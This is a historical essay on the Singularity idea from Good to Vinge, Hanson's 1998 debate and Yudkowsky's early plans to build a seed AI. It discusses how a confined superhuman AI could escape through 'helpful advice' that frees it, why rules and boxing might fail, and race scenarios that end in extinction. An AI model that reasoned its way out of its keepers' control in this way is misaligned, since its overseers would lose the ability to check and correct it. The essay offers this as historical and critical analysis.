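# The Singularity in Early Futurist Thought and the Idea of a Safe Passage Through It

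## The Singularity idea and the people who took it up by 2000

In futurist writing, the Singularity is the technological creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the break in history that its proponents expect to follow. By 2000 a small group of transhumanists had taken up the idea. Transhumanists hold that people may and should use technology to exceed their biological limits, and this group expected machines more intelligent than themselves within decades. Most of them looked forward to the Singularity, but many also thought it could end the human race. Between 1993 and 2004, they and a few outsiders argued over how humanity, or whatever it values, could survive the change and end up better off.

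### From von Neumann to Vinge

The term "singularity" comes from mathematics. In *John von Neumann*, a memorial tribute to his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not continue in its familiar form. Later writers usually credit the remark to von Neumann, but Ulam's sentence summarises a conversation and does not make clear which speaker chose the word. The sentence follows a passage on von Neumann's worry that civilisation might stop valuing abstract science, and it does not mention intelligent machines.

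The statistician I. J. Good added machines to the idea in a 1965 article, "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

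The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, sets out the argument step by step. A machine more intelligent than humans will be better than humans at designing machines, so it can design one more intelligent than the best that humans can design. If humans designed the first machine, that machine can design one more intelligent than itself, and the same reasoning applies to each successor. Chalmers notes that the argument assumes that intelligence exists, that it can be compared between systems, and that each machine does what it is capable of. Disasters, lack of interest or deliberate prevention could stop the sequence. Chalmers calls these obstacles "defeaters", and some plans for surviving the Singularity amount to choosing one of them.

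Machines could also become ever more intelligent without an "explosion". In "Three Major Singularity Schools", an essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2007), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared the process to nuclear fission, which runs away only if each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. The total is the sum of a geometric series. If each improvement triggers half a further one, the first leads to a total of two (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) and the process stops. At 0.9 the total is ten. The sum grows without limit only at 1 or above. Good gave no reason in his paragraph to think that the true figure is high enough for an explosion, and much of the later argument about how fast the Singularity would come depends on this point.

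An article on Gizmodo points out that people who quote Good tend to leave out two of his points. The first is his opening claim that "the survival of man" depends on people building such a machine soon. The second is his condition that the machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thus presented the machine as both a rescue and a threat, so the problem of safe passage was there from the start. His condition is also close to circular, since people would need a docile machine to learn how to keep it docile. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, quoted the condition in his essay *Technological Singularity* (1993) and objected that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool" at all.

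Vinge named the idea in an opinion article that Chalmers dates to 1983. He first met the problem as a novelist, when he extrapolated technology in a straightforward way and found that the resulting future contained beings more intelligent than himself. *Re: What is the singularity?* (Yudkowsky, 2001) quotes a passage from one of Vinge's books in which history reaches "a place where extrapolation breaks down and new models must be applied". Vinge was thinking of the centre of a black hole, where the known laws of physics no longer apply.

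### Three meanings and three dangers

By the end of the 1990s the meaning of "Singularity" had drifted. When a columnist in the programmers' magazine *Dr. Dobb's Journal* used it for the rushing pace of technical change, Yudkowsky replied in March 2000 with a letter headed "The True Name of the Singularity". Yudkowsky explained that the term had first meant a mathematical function going to infinity, then the centre of a black hole, then a failure of prediction, and finally infinities again. Futurists had drawn many graphs that shot upwards at some date. One had materials science reaching the level of single atoms in 2040. Another showed world population, which fits a hyperbola better than an exponential curve, becoming infinite in 2029. A hyperbola of the form 1/(T − t) reaches infinity at time T, whereas an exponential keeps doubling but is finite at every date. But a population curve has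 nothing to do with intelligence. Yudkowsky insisted that the word really meant the rise of greater-than-human intelligence and the resulting breakdown of prediction.

Yudkowsky had helped to spread the confusion, and partly admitted it. He and others had speculated that if computing speed doubles every two years, and computers then take over the research, the next doubling would take one year, the one after that six months, and the next three months. These intervals add up to four years, so speed would pass every finite limit within that time. Chalmers calls this a "speed explosion" and traces it to a 1985 article by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. A speed explosion is logically separate from Good's argument, because a machine can get faster without getting more intelligent. Physical limits would stop either process before infinity, though perhaps far above the human level.

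The essay of 2007 sorted the uses into three schools, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

| Meaning | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change | Technology feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Progress follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new technologies fairly well |
| Event horizon | Minds better than human ones will make a future different in kind | Only an equally intelligent mind could foresee it, so people can predict nothing about it |
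| Intelligence explosion | Better minds will design still better minds | The feedback runs away and produces superintelligence before it meets physical limits |

Superintelligence, in the last row, means a mind far beyond human ability in practically every field. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay puts the inventor Ray Kurzweil, known for his growth curves, in the first school, Vinge in the second, and Good and Yudkowsky in the third. The schools' core claims support one another, but their strong claims conflict. Anyone who extends today's curve of computing power to 2099, past the arrival of superhuman minds, is predicting what the second school calls unpredictable and assuming a pace that the third expects to end. The classification is clear and useful, but a supporter of one school wrote it, seven years after the letter.

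Each view of the Singularity implies a different danger. Suppose that in 2020 a laboratory switches on a machine that designs computer chips better than any engineer alive. For a believer in accelerating change, the machine continues an existing trend, and the danger is that laws, jobs and defences against new weapons will lag behind. Societies can at least see the trend and prepare. Someone who takes the Singularity to be a horizon worries that no plan made beforehand is worth much, because nobody can foresee what the machine's successors will do. On the third view, the machine starts redesigning itself. The danger then lies in the goals it has on the first day, because a few weeks later it may be too late for anyone to correct them.

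The strict horizon view makes safe passage a pointless subject, because nobody can steer towards an outcome about which nothing can be known. By 1998, Vinge's own position was milder, and it left some room for planning. In a message that the economist Robin Hanson (1998) forwarded to a mailing list under the title *Singularity: Vinge responds*, Vinge reduced the idea to two claims: that superhuman intelligence looked like a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress it brought would be "qualitatively less understandable" than past advances.

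Another definition circulated among transhumanists. *Selected Items from the Extropianism FAQ*, by Hibbert, Eder and colleagues, defined the Singularity as the moment when technical progress is fastest, just before physical limits slow it down. The 2007 essay dismissed this definition because nothing follows from it. The FAQ is more valuable for its worked example of how people arrived at their dates. It estimates that the brain has 10¹¹ neurons, each with 1,000 synapses and a peak rate of 1,000 firings a second, for a total of 10¹⁷ bits a second. A personal computer in 1998 could process about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ bits a second, and the cost of hiring one engineer would buy about a hundred of them. Together they would still be too slow by a factor of about 50,000, which is nearly sixteen doublings, or 32 years at one doubling every two years. This calculation gives a date of 2030, though the FAQ gives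 "about the year 2035" as the most common guess. Yudkowsky's letter already dismissed 2035 as obsolete. Chalmers later made the more serious objection that the obstacle to AI was finding the right algorithms, so hardware trends were a poor guide to the date.

### The mailing lists and the institutes

Nearly all of this happened outside universities, much of it by email. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988 and founded the Extropy Institute in 1992. They coined "extropy" to mean the opposite of entropy, and the outlook associated with it was optimistic, pro-technology and mostly libertarian. The institute's mailing list, the Extropians list, became the main meeting place. In early 1998 the philosophers Nick Bostrom and David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association, partly to make the movement more academic and more open to other politics.

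An exchange that Hanson organised in 1998 gives a fair idea of how many people were involved. Hanson records in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea and 13 did. Vinge then replied, and the argument moved to the Extropians list for two weeks. Hanson had invited the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson, the roboticist Hans Moravec, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, and Good, but none of these five was among the 13. Those who commented included the novelists Gregory Benford and David Brin, along with regulars of the transhumanist lists such as More, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and the Swedish neuroscience student Anders Sandberg.

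Some of the regulars wanted to do more than talk. In April 1999 Yudkowsky (1999), in *LIST: Singularitarians*, announced a separate, restricted list for people who wanted to bring about the Singularity "as fast as possible". He reported three complaints about the Extropians list: too little discussion of what to do now, too many members without resources, and too many poor posts. The new list was open to people with time, brains, influence or money. He considered brains to be in oversupply, so he was ready to admit "any random millionaire" with a passing interest. This was the group most intent on causing the Singularity, yet its rules excluded philosophy, ethics and morality as topics, along with the question of whether a given future was desirable in principle. Members could discuss these on the Extropians list.

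According to the wiki entry *Singularitarianism*, by steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala, a transhumanist using the name Mark Plus coined the word "Singularitarian". In January 2000, Yudkowsky's Singularitarian Principles narrowed it to someone who works to bring the Singularity about for the benefit of all humanity. The meaning later broadened again, and the word could refer to anyone who merely expected a Singularity.

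The SL4 mailing list, whose name stands for "Shock Level Four", carried its first message on 6 February 2000 and covered superintelligent AI and the risk of human extinction. On 27 July, Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Both dates come from the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Yudkowsky had proposed such a body in *The Plan to Singularity* (1999). When the artist Natasha Vita-More asked whether the institute meant to study the coming Singularity or to "exercise a belief system", he answered, "Neither. We're here to build the superintelligence." Atkins (2000) quoted his answer back to the list in *Re: Simplify! A modest proposal*.

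The institute had few resources for that ambition, and this was still true in 2004. In *The SIAI Voice*, its director, Tyler Emerson (2004), thanked the nine donors of March and April 2004, who gave roughly $9,000 in total, $7,000 of it from one man. The institute was trying to raise $10,000 in matching funds towards what Emerson called a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky, and its team for building the world's first general AI had two confirmed members.

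### Uploading, nanotechnology, seed AI and hard takeoff

AI was one of several possible routes to the Singularity. Emerson also listed brain-computer interfaces, biological enhancement, genetic engineering and computer emulation of scanned brains as ways to create smarter-than-human minds. The institute chose AI because a small organisation could start on it and make a difference to it, and because it seemed likely to arrive first.

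Uploading means moving a human mind from the brain to a computer. Hibbert and colleagues start from the premise that memory, belief and personality lie in the connections between neurons. Instruments precise enough to map those connections would let engineers model the whole network, neuron by neuron, in a program that rewires itself as a brain does when it learns. The program should then have the same personality as the original. In a more gradual version, tiny computers replace the neurons one at a time, so that consciousness continues without a break and there is never a duplicate. Transhumanists disagreed about whether the result would be the same person. The practical attraction was speed. According to the FAQ, uploads would think hundreds to thousands of times faster than a living brain. At a thousand times the speed, a year of thought would take less than nine hours. An uploaded person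 might therefore be the first transhuman, a mind somewhat beyond the human level that still had a human past.

Molecular nanotechnology is the hypothetical building of objects atom by atom. The physicist Richard Feynman observed in 1959 that it seemed to violate no law of physics, and Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) made it famous. Its central device is a desktop factory that could make almost anything, including copies of itself, within hours. If copying took ten hours, one factory could become more than 16 million in ten days. Enthusiasts therefore expected an end to poverty and disease, but they also feared weapons that could multiply faster than anyone could respond. The FAQ's author on nanotechnology personally expected it in 20 or 25 years. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that such machines could never work.

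In *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, Yudkowsky defined seed AI as AI for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Such a program studies its own design, improves it, and then uses the improved version to do the same again. It does not need to be very capable when it starts. In the same announcement, he described Friendly AI as "goal architectures for benevolence". More fully, a Friendly AI is one whose goals stay good for humanity while it rewrites itself.

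People disagreed most about how quickly a seed AI would improve. In a hard takeoff, it goes from roughly human to vastly superhuman intelligence within hours or days. In a soft takeoff, this takes years or decades. The speed determines whether people can notice and repair a mistake. Nanotechnology also matters because even a fast-thinking AI would have to wait for factories and laboratories unless it had molecular machinery, which could let it act on the physical world at closer to the speed of its thought.

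### "Safe passage" and five questions

"Safe passage" is a summary label, not an established phrase of the period. It means that humanity, or what humanity values, survives the arrival of superintelligence and fares well afterwards. Writers of the time used several expressions for this. Emerson's bulletin uses "a safe singularity", "a Friendly singularity" and "a beneficial singularity" interchangeably within a few pages. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2004), in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, preferred the phrase in his title and also wrote of "Singularity Stewardship". These terms are not quite synonyms, since a Singularity could be safe in the sense that nobody dies of it and still be one that nobody would choose.

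The image of a crossing comes from the period. In the *Singularitarian FAQ* the Singularity is a horizon, and everything changes once it "is crossed". On a mailing list in August 1999 a newcomer asked what people meant by "surviving singularity", and Eugene Leitl replied that travelling into it meant "crossing a sea of turmoil". Yudkowsky (1999), in *Re: Singularity?*, contradicted this. Given a worldwide computer network, some freely available seed AI code and a poorly secured nanotechnology laboratory online, he wrote, "the whole thing will be over before anyone has time to panic". Leitl's image implies that people would have time to influence events during the crossing, whereas in Yudkowsky's version everything depends on what they have done before it starts.

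Proposals based on such different views are hard to compare unless we ask the same questions about each. Five questions are enough, and Good's 1965 paragraph illustrates how to use them.

1. What is the danger? Good had two in view: that humanity would not survive without the machine, and that the machine would not be docile.
2. Who or what carries humanity across? For Good it was the machine. Others would nominate enhanced humans, a team of programmers, governments or a worldwide network.
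3. What has to survive? Good wrote "man". That might mean human bodies, the people now alive in whatever form, or only the things they care about, and someone who hopes to upload will not give the same answer as someone who does not.
4. Who decides? Good's paragraph names nobody, either to build the machine or to give it instructions.
5. What happens if the plan fails? Good had no second plan. He was counting on the machine to explain how to control it, and a machine that was not docile would have no reason to.

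## Vernor Vinge's question of whether the Singularity can be guided

Vinge did not trust Good's machine to explain how people could control it, so he looked for safety elsewhere. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would be able to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that "the human era will be ended" shortly afterwards. He wrote the essay for a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored that March. In it he asked whether people could avoid the Singularity and, if not, whether they could guide events so as to survive. He answered no to the first question and gave a hesitant perhaps to the second.

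### Four routes and a date

Vinge saw four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might come about:

- Engineers build a computer that is "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a single superhuman entity.
- The connection between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
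- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect directly.

Every route except the biological one depends heavily on better hardware, and Vinge based his date largely on the steady growth of computing power. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such promises for thirty years. Vinge therefore gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. Current forecasts from the AI Futures Project fall inside that window. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows the work down.

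Vinge argued by analogy that the change would be fast. Natural selection tests a new design by letting animals live or die with it, which takes generations. People can simulate the results in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such simulations much faster still would be as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. The analogy makes a speed-up plausible but doesn't establish how fast it would be.

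Vinge allowed that the Singularity might never happen. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines Corporation held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks. Most participants agreed that hardware equal to the brain was ten to forty years away. A minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than most people believed, in which case the machines of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. If the minority was right, Vinge expected the growth of computing power to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design of ever more complex chips. People would then enjoy a golden age, but progress would end.

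Vinge did not think that people could choose to prevent the Singularity. Even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it, he wrote, work towards the Singularity would continue. He argued that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

This argument is in tension with Vinge's insistence that a superhuman machine would be nobody's tool, because a machine that its owner cannot use gives the owner no advantage. The argument works only if competitors profit from every step before the last and cannot tell which step is the last. Vinge seems to have believed this, since he expected the decisive event to surprise even the researchers, who would think they were "just tweaking some parameters". He did not consider a treaty with inspections, which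 would let governments check on their rivals and give them less reason to fear that a rival would build one first.

### Confinement and rules

Drexler had agreed in *Engines of Creation* that superhuman minds were coming and would be dangerous. He proposed to constrain them with physical barriers or rules, so that people could examine their results and use them safely. Vinge called this Good's machine "with a dose of caution" and rejected both safeguards.

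Vinge used a thought experiment to argue that physical barriers would not reliably confine a superhuman machine. In it, you are locked in your house with a narrow data link to your masters, who think a million times more slowly than you do. He thought that over some years of your own time, you could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. At that ratio, a year of your thought takes your masters about 32 seconds. If they spend an eight-hour working day checking one piece of advice, you have some 900 years to prepare the next. Confinement can fail even if the machine's keepers are careful, because they built it for its advice and will sooner or later act on something they cannot fully check.

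They could stop the machine while they read, which would take away its extra time. Vinge does not discuss this option. Stopping the machine would also make it much less useful than a rival's machine that never stops, which brings back the problem of competition.

Vinge called the prisoner in this story "weakly superhuman" because it has human abilities but thinks much faster. He guessed that such a mind would burn out within a few weeks of outside time, which at a million times human speed is tens of thousands of years. "Strong superhumanity" would be different in kind. Vinge could not say what it would be like, but he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years of dog life, would ever arrive at a human insight. Rewiring the dog's mind before speeding it up might give a different result. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence pictured the weak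 kind, but that the strong kind was a better guide to the world after the Singularity. His argument against confinement assumes only the weak kind, which makes it more persuasive because readers need not believe in anything beyond a very fast human.

Vinge's example of rules for machines was Asimov's Laws, which the robots in Isaac Asimov's fiction must obey. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them, so human competition would favour the dangerous version. If two weapons firms each owned a design machine, and only one machine had to show that a proposal was harmless before releasing it, the other firm would deliver first.

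This objection is economic and doesn't address whether the rules would work. It is weak if the builder has no rivals or if safety reduces performance only slightly. Vinge did not estimate how much performance would be lost. He still called the dream "a wonderful one" and imagined a willing slave, a thousand times as capable as its owner, that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9% of its time free.

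Vinge considered how bad the Singularity might be if nobody could prevent or confine it. He thought physical extinction was possible but not the scariest outcome, and he pointed to how people treat animals. Superhuman entities might still use minds of roughly human ability as components in their own lower functions or as controllers for machines. Some of these minds might only process signals. Others might be quite human, except for a one-sided devotion to their task that would have put them in a mental hospital in the 1990s. They might be the nearest thing to humanity that was left. On this view, the survival of human-level minds would not guarantee a good result.

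Vinge recalled a possible protection, Good's "Meta-Golden Rule": treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of Vinge's friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior party gains by following it.

### Amplifying human intelligence

Vinge hoped people could guide the Singularity because they would start it. He compared it to an avalanche, which small things can trigger, and wrote that "we have the freedom to establish initial conditions", which might make events less harmful than they would otherwise be. He admitted that nobody could be sure which nudge was right.

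Vinge's main candidate for guiding the Singularity was intelligence amplification, or IA, which means using networks and interfaces to make people more intelligent instead of building an artificial mind. He thought IA would be much easier to achieve than AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind. He guessed that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He wanted researchers to see that work on interfaces and networks might have results as profound and wild as those of AI, though he did not want AI funding cut. Ray Kurzweil later made merging with machines the centre of his own plan.

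Several of the projects Vinge proposed needed only an ordinary computer science department. One was to let teams of a human and a computer enter chess tournaments. Programs could already beat almost all human players, but few people had studied how strong a human using one might become. Admitting computers to tournaments had encouraged chess programming, and Vinge hoped that admitting mixed teams would do the same for intelligence amplification (IA). In another project, people on a local network would work as a "combination organism", with software that kept the group on its subject and separated each member's expertise from the member's ego. He meant this for teams with a task, and warned that in a political meeting it would only strengthen whoever wrote the rules.

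Direct links to the brain were further off. Even a connection of 100 bits a second would help stroke patients who could otherwise only pick words from menus. A link into the optic nerve might carry about a million bits a second, but surgeons would have to place a huge web of electrodes with extreme precision. Vinge therefore suggested experiments on animal embryos, whose brains could grow around the electrodes from the start. He thought the internet was the project moving fastest, although nobody was directing it. He believed that advice from users of Usenet, its network of discussion groups, was already keeping computer systems from collapsing under their own complexity.

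IA is attractive for safety because people would be part of the new intelligence and would not have to guard it. Vinge had hoped to find "clearly safer approaches" in IA, but near the end of his list of projects he admitted that he had not. An informal reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". People also evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from scratch might be kinder than one with "a kernel based on fang and talon". Even an internet that woke up together with all of humanity could look like a nightmare. Vinge was sure only that these projects deserved consideration and might give people more options.

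Vinge's argument about competition raises a further doubt, which he did not spell out. Rival firms and armies would have the same reasons to upgrade their staff as to upgrade their machines, and nobody would want to stop first. He also did not say who should choose among the projects or what to do if the nudge went wrong.

### The best outcome Vinge could imagine

At the end of the essay, Vinge imagined that people could have whatever Singularity they wanted. He thought they would ask for humans to become their own successors, so that the new beings would remember where they came from and do less injustice. Those who chose to stay as they were would be treated kindly, and perhaps would even appear to be masters of "godlike slaves". Everyone could live for as long as the universe could support life.

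Even this world troubled Vinge. He argued that a mind that never grows cannot live forever, because after a few thousand years it would resemble "a repeating tape loop" more than a person. But a mind that keeps growing may eventually feel little kinship with the person it used to be. Strongly superhuman minds would also exchange thoughts much faster than speech allows. They could copy and merge parts of themselves, and grow or shrink to suit the problem at hand. Vinge concluded that such an era would not fit ideas of good and evil that assume separate, unchanging minds with limited communication between them.

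Vinge expected knowledge, memory and thought to last. It was much less clear whether a particular person would, since in his best case the person grows into something else. Someone who wants safe passage for the people now alive might reasonably object that this outcome doesn't provide it.

### Planning for a future that nobody can foresee

In the essay, Vinge urged his readers to choose the initial conditions with care, but this advice is hard to reconcile with his statement that science-fiction writers had run into "an opaque wall across the future".

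Bostrom raised this conflict in Hanson's 1998 exchange and denied that the future was so hard to predict. He argued that people would create the first superintelligence, and that it would have the values they gave it unless they made a serious mistake. Intelligence alone would not make it rebel in favour of a nobler purpose. It might care only about turning the matter of the universe into park benches, if someone built it that way. Someone who knew the builders' values could therefore predict a good deal, though Bostrom's exception for mistakes is a large one.

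The programmer Hal Finney disputed a comparison often used to argue that people cannot foresee what follows the Singularity: posthumans would be to humans as humans are to insects, and insects understand nothing about humans. Finney replied that insects may not understand anything at all, so the fair test is whether an insect's built-in model of the world works as well on humans as on other things. It often does. A butterfly avoids large animals, which also protects it from human collectors. Lice, fleas and cockroaches have lived off humans for ages without predicting what humans think. In the same way, people might foresee some simple facts about posthuman behaviour and miss nearly everything else.

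This is encouraging for planners, because the facts that matter may be simple ones, such as whether posthumans will want the same land and energy as people do. But insects adapted to a world of large animals over a very long time, through the deaths of those whose models failed. Even so, a cockroach that flees from a footstep will still eat poisoned bait. People would have no such period of adaptation before they met their first posthuman.

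Hanson doubted that the scale from goldfish to human to posthuman made sense. He argued that goldfish fail to understand people because they cannot think abstractly at all, whereas general language lets humans represent nearly anything explained to them in enough detail. When something is too large for one person's memory, a group can manage it, as groups already do with systems that no single member understands. The physicist Michael Nielsen added that prediction does not require certainty. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody knew the result, but the evidence made a Clinton victory very likely. Physics also rules out some futures, since even a dominant AI could probably not send signals faster than light.

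In his reply, Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson. His intuition still favoured the strong claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more "level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In this view, the conscious part of a superhuman mind might be no deeper than a human one but sit on top of a vast unconscious organisation, so that the creature would resemble a person with extraordinarily good intuition. Vinge also agreed that people should go on speculating, and wrote that if the Singularity came slowly, "it is a matter of life and death that we do so".

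### How much time there would be

On the remaining question of speed, Hanson objected as an economist. An engineer who repeatedly made herself 1% more intelligent would achieve each gain faster than the last if the task stayed equally hard. If the first gain took a year, all the later ones would take only another hundred years in total, the same kind of runaway as in a speed explosion. But people usually make the easiest improvements first. If each gain were 1% harder than the one before, every gain would take a full year and she would improve at a steady 1% annually. If the difficulty rose faster than that, she would slow down.

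Hanson thought experience suggested that improvements become harder to make. Average IQ scores had climbed throughout the twentieth century without accelerating. Computers had made chip designers far more capable, yet chips had not improved any faster. In standard economics, quicker calculation makes some kinds of production cheaper, which raises world output once but does not permanently raise its growth rate. Hanson also used history to dispute Vinge's analogy with simulation. Progress had sped up enormously over the last hundred thousand years while human brains ran at the same speed, and computers had then become vastly faster without much effect on the pace of progress.

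Finney answered that computers might still have been too small a share of the world's total thinking power to matter. In a few decades they would be nearly all of it, and their effect might then appear suddenly. Hanson replied that even if economic growth followed total computing power, the economy would double perhaps every two years, and he was not sure that this was fast enough for Vinge. That is still about 41% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown, so Hanson's argument is more convincing against a change within days than against a drastic change.

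Max More asked why a human-level AI should at once build something better than itself, when humans have the same level of intelligence and have not managed to. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, called this the best objection anyone had raised. He answered that an AI with every human ability would already be well beyond human level, because it would also have a computer's speed and precision. He pictured the champion Garry Kasparov joined to the chess computer Deep Blue, so that when Kasparov wonders how to get a queen to a certain square, Deep Blue goes through a million moves in a fraction of a second. An AI might have a similar feel for program code, and so improve its own code far better than its human programmers could.

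But he conceded that More could be right. All humans have roughly the same level of intelligence, and that level might be a barrier at which AIs would stop too. Yudkowsky guessed that an AI could be stuck there for ten years at most. More also expected that even a superintelligence would have to wait for experiments, money and people's cooperation.

Hanson never got the defence of a fast Singularity that he wanted from Vinge himself. In an email on 11 September, Yudkowsky protested that Vinge was busy and that his supporters could make the case for him. Hanson objected that Yudkowsky was defending his own idea, not Vinge's. Five days later Hanson gave up, complaining that Vinge held dramatic opinions about speed but would not argue for them. The complaint was largely fair, since Vinge had mostly repeated his comparison with natural selection when pressed on the point.

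Vinge hoped for a slow Singularity, which he wrote would be "ever so much safer", but he expected a fast one. In a message to the list, he ranked the possibilities, though he called it foolish to bet on them. A very hard takeoff from networks of many small processors came first. The second possibility was that no Singularity would happen because programmers would never learn to manage complex software. IA, his main hope in 1993, tied for third with a gentle scenario in which humanity and its machines gradually become one organism.

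He also described how the competition that made a ban useless might end. Two states each run a secret military programme to create a superhuman mind, and each believes that the first to succeed will win permanently. They spy on each other with better and better technology until the race is in its final hours and both sides take enormous risks. "That might be a real extinction event," Vinge wrote. He had still found no way to rule it out when he wrote his notes for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005* (2005), which include the question "What can we do to make the bad versions less likely?"

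## The Plan to Singularity and the case for getting there first

Six years before Vinge wrote down that question, Yudkowsky had published an answer. *The Plan to Singularity*, which he wrote in 1999 and 2000, proposed creating a superhuman mind as soon as possible, before somebody created a weapon that killed everyone. It treated safety mainly as a matter of speed. Success meant that at least one transhuman existed "with enough power to prevent catastrophe" and to take the next step into the future. Failure meant any event that sterilised Earth and destroyed all intelligent life in the Solar System, since no Singularity could follow. Yudkowsky assumed that most of his readers wanted to share the Singularity with as much of humanity as possible, so a war that killed billions would probably count as a partial failure.

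By these definitions, humanity could lose most of its members and still succeed. The definition of success also leaves out what the transhuman wants.

### Nanotechnology as the deadline

Yudkowsky thought that molecular nanotechnology was the invention most likely to wipe out the human race. He pictured powerful organisations developing its military uses at full speed, keeping it from everyone else, and turning to blackmail or attack as soon as they had it. He argued that nuclear weapons have built-in limitations that make nuclear war unlikely, and that nanoweapons lack them. His deadline depended on this scenario, but he admitted that he found the descent into chaos hard to visualise and could find no account of the stages the technology would pass through.

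To decide what to build, he estimated when each technology would arrive if progress continued at its current rate and none of the others came first. He gave nanotechnology an even chance of arriving by 2010, and put AI and headbands linking brain and computer at 2020 and uploading at 2040. Nanotechnology would therefore come first, but he thought money and programmers could speed up AI fairly easily, whereas uploading was much harder to accelerate. He concluded that a seed AI had to be ready by 2010, and preferably by 2005, to arrive before the weapons. He presented these dates as deadlines, not as the most likely arrival dates.

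Yudkowsky called this kind of planning "navigation", which means comparing actions by how they change the odds of each future. In his example, one action gives a 30% chance of nanowar and a 50% chance of a Singularity, while another gives 20% and 45%. If a Singularity is worth 100 points, a nanowar −100 and anything else nothing, the first action scores 20 and the second 25, so it is worth accepting a lower chance of a Singularity to reduce the risk of nanowar. He never did the arithmetic himself, since he thought rough magnitudes were enough. He concluded that humanity could not be picky "at all" about what kind of Singularity it got. That follows only if every kind is worth far more than a nanowar, and a superintelligence that killed everyone would also score −100.

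Yudkowsky (2000) rejected another way to win the race, slowing nanotechnology down, under the heading "Nonsuppression" in *The Singularitarian Principles*. He expected that a ban in the democracies would leave the work to rogue states and terrorists, and that a law against nanotechnology would be extended to AI. Some transhumanists feared AI and put their hopes in nanotechnology, and he thought both camps would lose if they sabotaged each other. He also thought AI hardware might need nanotechnology. He did favour stopping dangerous technologies from spreading once they existed. His point about rogue states depends on their being able to build what the best laboratories in rich countries had not yet built.

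### Free code, rich donors and little publicity

Yudkowsky did not believe that one small team could write a mind by itself. He wanted programmers and companies around the world to do most of the work because the software would be useful to them along the way. The work would go roughly in this order:

1. Volunteers write Flare, a programming language that makes programs easy for other programs to read and annotate.
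2. An open-source project builds Aicore, a general reasoning framework. Programmers add modules for particular subjects, such as cash-flow analysis. Companies adopt it because it finds bugs and makes software cheaper to write.
3. The two projects together produce a compiler that can read and rewrite any program, including its own.
4. A research team turns the best version of Aicore into Elisson, a seed AI that understands every part of its own design.

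Yudkowsky took as his model Eurisko, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat that had done well at tasks from game-playing to chip design. He expected to need four years to attract a substantial number of users, which left six years for everything else. He conceded that this timeline made the date on his "Singularity 2005" T-shirt "a touch unrealistic".

He hoped that Silicon Valley millionaires would pay. He guessed that $100,000 to $1 million would support one or two projects, and that $100 million to $1 billion might be enough to beat the deadline. In spring 2004, nine donors together gave the institute $9,000, far less than either amount.

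The plan also included ways to evade regulation. Yudkowsky wanted copies of its materials in several countries so that the project could move to Australia or, if necessary, China. If a government banned AI research altogether, programmers might have to go underground and submit encrypted code anonymously. He had already dropped the idea of running the final program on computers across the internet, partly because it would attract regulators and protesters.

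He treated publicity as a similar hazard. The safest path, he wrote, relied on nobody outside a technology-loving minority hearing about the Singularity or believing in it, and he doubted that this was possible. He called the ethical question of leaving "the average guy" out of humanity's victory "somewhat moot" because everyone would find out eventually, though people could find out without being able to object. He still thought that if the project could reach the Singularity without it ever becoming a matter of public policy, perhaps it should. Articles for newcomers could leave out the most shocking ideas, but nobody who later read the whole story should feel lied to.

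His first answer to the question of who should decide how to program the final AI was "Well, me, of course." His more serious answer was whoever knew most about the seed AI. He feared that the institute's directors would lose their nerve at the last moment or insist on something like Asimov's Laws, which he considered unworkable. He also opposed leaving the decision to a government or a worldwide vote, because he regarded the choices as engineering questions. To protect the engineers from the directors, he proposed letting the engineers leave and take the code with them. The proposal did not protect the rest of humanity from the engineers.

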